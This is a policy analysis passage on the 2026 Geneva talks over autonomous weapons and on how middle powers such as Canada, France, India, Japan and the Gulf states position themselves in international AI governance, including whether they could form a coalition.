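The review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the American delegation had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons, and objected repeatedly on procedure. Israel also opposed binding rules.

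Magnus Løvold, who works for an organisation that wants a treaty, followed the changes to the text closely. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the majority gave way:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the text called for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.
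3. At about two in the morning, it called for negotiating "an instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold attributes the last two objections to Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia and the United States both wanted a weaker text, but by this account the Americans did not have to make the final objections themselves.

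The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which others governments could regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding agreement. The conference did meet the modest standard set by Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who had urged compromise because leaving with "empty hands" would be terrible.

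Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva forum and write one without the states that object. Campaigners did this with landmines in 1997. The resulting ban has well over a hundred members, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably lack many of the countries that build the weapons. It might still influence them by making some weapons harder to sell or to defend in public.

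### Whether the split matches the civilian one

The United States resists binding international rules in both fields, but different countries oppose it in each. In 2023 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 states that spoke most often at the March 2026 session. The United States, Russia and six others did not support a binding agreement, thirteen did, and five had not declared a position.

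Finland shows how the two fields differ. In January 2026 it left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and in September its president published the call for mandatory testing of frontier models. Both decisions make sense for a small country with a dangerous neighbour and no frontier developer, because testing rules would mostly burden foreign companies, while a weapons ban would bind Finland's own army.

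The same reasoning probably explains much of the wider pattern. Governments find it easier to support strict rules for technology that other countries make. Britain wants a global agreement on frontier AI, but it would have to give something up under a weapons treaty. Support for civilian rules is therefore poor evidence of how a government will behave when the rules apply to its own forces, though Britain's concern about frontier AI may still be sincere. Pakistan fits this pattern less well, since it has a large army but has long supported a treaty. It may expect India to get better weapons.

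India's position is close to Washington's in some ways. India (2025) voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons but said the Geneva convention was the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Because that forum works by consensus, India can block anything it dislikes there. Two months earlier, India had questioned a new phrase in the Geneva draft, "Context Appropriate Human Control & Judgement", and pointed out that the experts had already agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. The Pentagon also asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons, while the Red Cross wants "meaningful human control".

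The words "judgement" and "control" could lead to different rules. If a Marlander officer chooses an area, a time and a type of target, then launches a drone that picks out and attacks a vehicle by itself an hour later, the officer has exercised judgement. But if the officer cannot see the target or call the drone back, it is hard to say that a human controlled the attack.

Governments agree more about nuclear weapons. According to RNA Media, the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions about these weapons would remain firmly under human control. The United States has made a similar commitment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

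## How middle powers present themselves, and whether they form a group

The Geneva weapons talks split countries that work together on civilian AI, so the middle powers may not form a group, but their leaders increasingly talk as if they do. They present their countries mainly in four ways: as democracies that should act together, as an independent path between Washington and Beijing, as a voice for developing countries, and as trusted partners of the United States. Some governments use more than one of these, depending on the audience.

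### Carney and the democracies

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, did most to popularize the phrase "middle powers". In *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Carney (2026) said that the rules-based international order had ruptured and that great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He said that middle powers that negotiate alone with a dominant state "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He wanted them to combine and create "a third path with impact".

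Carney was addressing other governments and the investors in the room, to whom he listed Canada's energy, minerals and pension funds. He used the speech to support higher defence spending, new trade deals and "different coalitions for different issues". He said very little about AI. In one sentence, he said Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. He was less selective about partners in other fields, and announced new partnerships with China and Qatar.

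Canadian policy has since followed the speech fairly closely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes three tracks: building computing capacity that Canadians control, legislating against specific harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue. A broader AI bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026, Carney published a national AI strategy and warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026) reports that in September Carney's AI minister presented an alliance with Germany at a Canadian industry conference.

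Canada's public spending on computing does not match its ambition to avoid relying on American cloud companies. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada did not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border". But Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion that the Canadian government has committed to computing.

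Carney also wants to stay close to Washington. ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026) reports that in Dublin in mid-June he again urged middle powers to look beyond alignment with the United States. ANI also reports him saying that Canada and the European Union together had more people than the United States or China, though they have fewer than China. A few days later, at Evian, his government backed a proposal for an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Carney's method allows different partners for different issues, but it is hard to reconcile an American-led alliance on AI with a third path on the same issue. Geography may explain why he supports both. The Montreal foreign-policy forum CORIM cites continental defence and trade as reasons Ottawa cannot break with Washington under any president.

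Not all other leaders accepted Carney's account of the world. According to Prospect's *Rupture?* (2026), within days of the speech Carney and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, were "diverging sharply in public" over whether the old order had broken down.

### Macron and independence

Emmanuel Macron also wants a path between the superpowers, but he stresses independence from foreign suppliers more than membership of a group. In New Delhi he praised Europe and India for choosing that path. He was addressing India as a possible partner and customer, as well as Europeans, and he used the argument to support European models, small models that run on phones, and later more public money for French AI. During the same visit, he and Modi agreed on a pathway for India to buy 114 French Rafale fighter jets, according to the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026),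 which reprints a New York Times report. An Indian minister could reasonably conclude that Macron's idea of independence includes buying from France.

Macron has followed his words with some resistance to Washington. According to Brookings researchers, France at first opposed the European Union's entry into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, though the Union joined in late June 2026. But Mistral, the French company at the centre of his argument, increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. France could quickly switch from an American chatbot to Mistral's, but Mistral would find it much harder to replace Nvidia.

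Macron also keeps France closer to the United States than to China. France is a NATO ally of the United States, and at Evian Macron asked for continued access to American models, proposed a platform for democracies, and did not threaten to turn to China.

### Modi, Lula and the developing countries

At the New Delhi summit, Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or do good, and said AI would lead to destruction if it became "directionless". Michael Kratsios used the same comparison that week to warn against too much fear. Modi wanted delegates to ask what AI could do for people now. The Indian government presented itself as the voice of developing countries and offered India's large market and many software workers as a test case. This position supports arguments for cheap access, models for local languages, and treating AI as a public good.

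On the Friday of the summit, India became the tenth member of Pax Silica. The other nine members at the time, including Qatar and Japan, were all rich. India had also just reached an interim trade deal that was to cut American tariffs on its goods from 50 to 18 percent. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, calls the country's approach "strategic autonomy", which in practice means working with whoever suits India on a given question. The policy is sensible for India, but makes it a less reliable spokesman for countries such as Bolivia and Sri Lanka, whose leaders attended the summit and which have much less to offer Washington.

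Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Brazilian president, presents his country in a similar way but relies more on the United Nations. In July 2025 he hosted the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia and India, in Rio de Janeiro, where they adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil and India disagree about autonomous weapons, however. Brazil wants to negotiate a treaty, while India prefers a forum where it can block a decision. Developing countries that want a spokesman would have to choose between the two on this issue.

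### Japan and the Gulf states as trusted partners

Japan and the Gulf monarchies present themselves to Washington more than to one another. In October 2025 Japan signed a technology agreement with the United States in which both governments promised to cooperate on AI policy and exports, and that December it became a founding member of Pax Silica. The United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to finance data centres in the United States. In return, these governments hope for chips, investment and early access to models. Chatham House considers the Emirates to be aligning with the United States "from a position of strength", because it has money and was the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate venture.

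The American order of June 2026 was a hard test of this approach. Trusted partners lost access to Anthropic's newest models along with everyone else. They may keep access next time if Washington creates an official list of exceptions.

Japan and the Emirates also do things that the Trump administration would not. Japan signed the Paris Call in November, and the Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, signed the September statement in favour of mandatory testing. Japan is also funding Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry as a partial alternative to American AI. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it. Noetra plans to run its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so they will still depend on American hardware.

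### Six countries compared

The table's last column refers to the two texts on frontier AI that governments signed in late 2026: the September call for mandatory testing and the softer Paris Call of November.

| Country | View of frontier capability | Main aim | Ties to American suppliers | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Finance ministry doubts the frontier is worth the cost | Wide use at low cost | American firms are building much of its compute | On neither list |
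| France | Macron accepts that the models can be dangerous | Independence from foreign suppliers | Mistral needs Nvidia and Microsoft | EU AI Act applies; Paris list only |
| United Kingdom | Tests the models itself; Burnham thinks self-improving AI may be near | Safety standards and secure access | Close; helps American firms test models | Wants a G20 agreement; Paris list only |
| Canada | Joined the Five Eyes warning about AI hacking | Compute under Canadian control, plus coalitions | Close, despite a trade war | On both lists |
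| South Korea | Planned a frontier project after Mythos appeared | Competitive Korean models | Buys Nvidia chips, sells memory | On neither list |
| United Arab Emirates | Spends heavily enough to suggest high expectations | Hosting compute | Partner in Stargate | September list only |

The column on capability is the least certain, because most of these governments have not published a forecast and some entries are inferred from their spending. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht again accuses middle powers of underrating AI progress. By late 2026 that was hard to argue about Britain, which measures AI progress, or South Korea, which changed its plans because of it. India is a better example, but its finance ministry objects mainly to the price.

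Close ties to American suppliers do not seem to stop a government from supporting strict rules. The Emirates, which have committed heavily to American technology, signed a call for mandatory testing that Kratsios would presumably reject. India talks more about autonomy and is on neither list. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have joined late or objected to the wording, but a leader's description of the country's place in the world is a poor guide to what the government will sign.

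### Whether shared weakness produces shared interests

GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers want to reshape the global order but must first work out how to cooperate. They do share some interests. None wants to lose access to a model without warning, and all would benefit from hearing quickly about a dangerous failure in an American or Chinese laboratory.

Middle powers' economic interests are less alike. Winter-Levy and his co-authors distinguish middle powers that play a large part in the supply chain for frontier AI from those that are mainly exposed to its effects. For example, when memory chips are scarce, South Korean manufacturers earn more and Indian data centres pay more. The French company Mistral wants to sell its models to other governments, but Kenya's government may prefer a free Chinese model.

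Even countries with identical interests can end up competing. Suppose an American company plans to build one data centre, in either Marland or its neighbour. The centre would be worth $500 million a year to its host. Each government could demand guaranteed access to the company's best models, worth another $100 million a year, but the company would rather not grant it. If only one government makes the demand, the company builds in the other country. If both do or neither does, it picks one at random.

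| | Neighbour demands access | Neighbour drops the demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Marland demands access** | $300 million | 0 |
| **Marland drops the demand** | $500 million | $250 million |

The figures are Marland's expected gains per year. If both countries insist on access, each has a 50% chance of $600 million, which is worth $300 million, compared with $250 million if neither insists. But each country gains by dropping the demand, whatever the other does, so both will probably drop it unless they have an agreement they can enforce. This is the contest Carney described at Davos.

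A coalition could change the result by giving its members something to lose. If both countries start by insisting, Marland gains $200 million a year if it alone stops. Membership would have to be worth more than that to Marland, and the other members would have to be willing to expel it. Real governments have begun to compete in similar ways. Qatar, the Emirates and Germany have made their own arrangements with Washington or with American companies, and European Union members compete to host shared computing centres.

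### The case for coordination

The easiest kind of cooperation is sharing knowledge about the models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries had asked to learn from the AI Security Institute after it tested Claude Mythos Preview, and she named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain also planned to publish advice on testing models. The rivalry in the Marland example hardly arises here, because countries can use better tests without giving up data centres.

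Britain has reasons of its own to want partners. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned in July that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it". The Carnegie Endowment, which quotes him, notes that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, a serious handicap if Britain wants to run large data centres by itself. Britain and Canada both lack scale, so a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, recommends that they put AI to use together.

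Brookings researchers propose a much larger project, the joint development of AI for factories, hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where American firms are less dominant than in chatbots. China is already very strong in this area and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the researchers advise middle powers to concentrate on systems where the buyer cares who runs the software, rather than compete on price. A rail operator, for example, might refuse a cheap Chinese signal controller because it could not be sure who else had access to it.

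They would pay for this largely through public purchasing. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Spending 1 percent of that on jointly developed AI would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public funding on offer for the Union's planned AI gigafactories. Governments would sign binding contracts in advance so that companies could borrow against them. Countries would have access to shared computing and models only while they contributed. Losing that access is the kind of penalty that might have kept Marland and its neighbour together.

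The Brookings researchers compare two European precedents. Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for delivering aircraft and had firm orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, produced years of standards work but no rival to the American cloud companies, because nobody was responsible for a product. Most of the AI agreements middle powers signed in 2026 look more like Gaia-X. The proposal would also cost several hundred billion dollars, and the researchers concede that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

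Countries can also cooperate more loosely while each builds on its own strengths. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge describes how governments use industrial policy to build and protect positions in the AI supply chain. Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in start-ups like a venture capital firm, and Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the word "workarounding" for cooperation among middle powers while they keep their ties to the United States and China. Such cooperation would give them more choices without forcing them to leave either side. "Workarounding" is also a more accurate term than "bloc" for what most of them already do.

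### The case against a bloc

Gideon Rachman, a foreign-affairs columnist, doubts that the project can overcome its members' dependence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing in November, days after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen without agreeing on anything significant. In an Indian newspaper column, *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, Tewari (2026) makes a similar point about countries that criticise the great-power order but are "structurally dependent" on it.

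Dependence is also the main reason to cooperate, but it makes a coalition easier to break because Washington can threaten each member separately. Brookings researchers think Washington might put conditions on chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use its security alliances to discourage governments from joining. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the draft did not name China, and officials could apply the same words to a project run by Japan and Germany. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

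Domestic politics is another obstacle. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether wealthy middle powers would accept the economic bargains needed to depend less on the United States and China, given how bitterly Europeans have fought over a trade agreement with South America. It also points out that some large developing countries keep strong ties with Russia, which might make it hard for Canada and Germany to share sensitive technology with them.

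Lindsay Newman of Chatham House argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) that the idea mistakenly treats states as the main competitors when private companies already have much of the power. She compares Nvidia's market value with Germany's and Japan's annual GDP, but the comparison is weak because market value is the price of a whole company and GDP is what a country produces in one year. She gives better examples from war and intelligence, where governments now rely on private firms for satellites and for detecting the misuse of AI.

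Anthropic obeyed the American order of June 2026 within hours, which is evidence against Newman's view. Companies have a great deal of power over foreign governments but much less over their own. If Newman is even partly right, a middle-power coalition would need to negotiate with the companies as well as with the US government, and the companies might welcome a single large customer.

There are also some aims that no coalition of middle powers can achieve alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, finds the same limit in the military AI summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits gave governments a place to develop voluntary safeguards, but have less influence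 because major powers stay away.

### Poorer countries and civil society

The term "middle powers" can also draw attention away from less powerful countries. Kendall's partners were rich Western democracies. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted Canada and the European Union to outline a "Middle Power Charter" in Montreal in October, and the charter's proposed founders were also rich Western democracies. Poorer countries have different problems. Anton Tamarovich, a Russian researcher, writes that the Global South has plenty of ambition but too few models, computers, skilled workers and reliable power stations. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that even Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become "data mines" and testing grounds for other countries' AI. Indian or French companies could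 treat them that way as easily as American ones.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that the New Delhi summit championed middle powers but gave companies too much influence and civil society too little. The summit recorded 600,000 participants, far more than any earlier one, and was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and campaigners had little part in the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. The only all-women panel was in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The paper also argues that when critics are absent, companies can define "sovereignty" to suit themselves, for example by applying the word to a government's purchase of a closed system that it cannot inspect.

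If more campaigners took part, they might ask who gains from a contract before a minister signs it, though this would not give Kenya a data centre. Some poorer countries also no longer wait for larger ones to speak for them. Kenya signed the September call for mandatory testing, Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, and Barbados held its own summit. The 2027 AI summit will be in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to help people who could not otherwise afford to attend.
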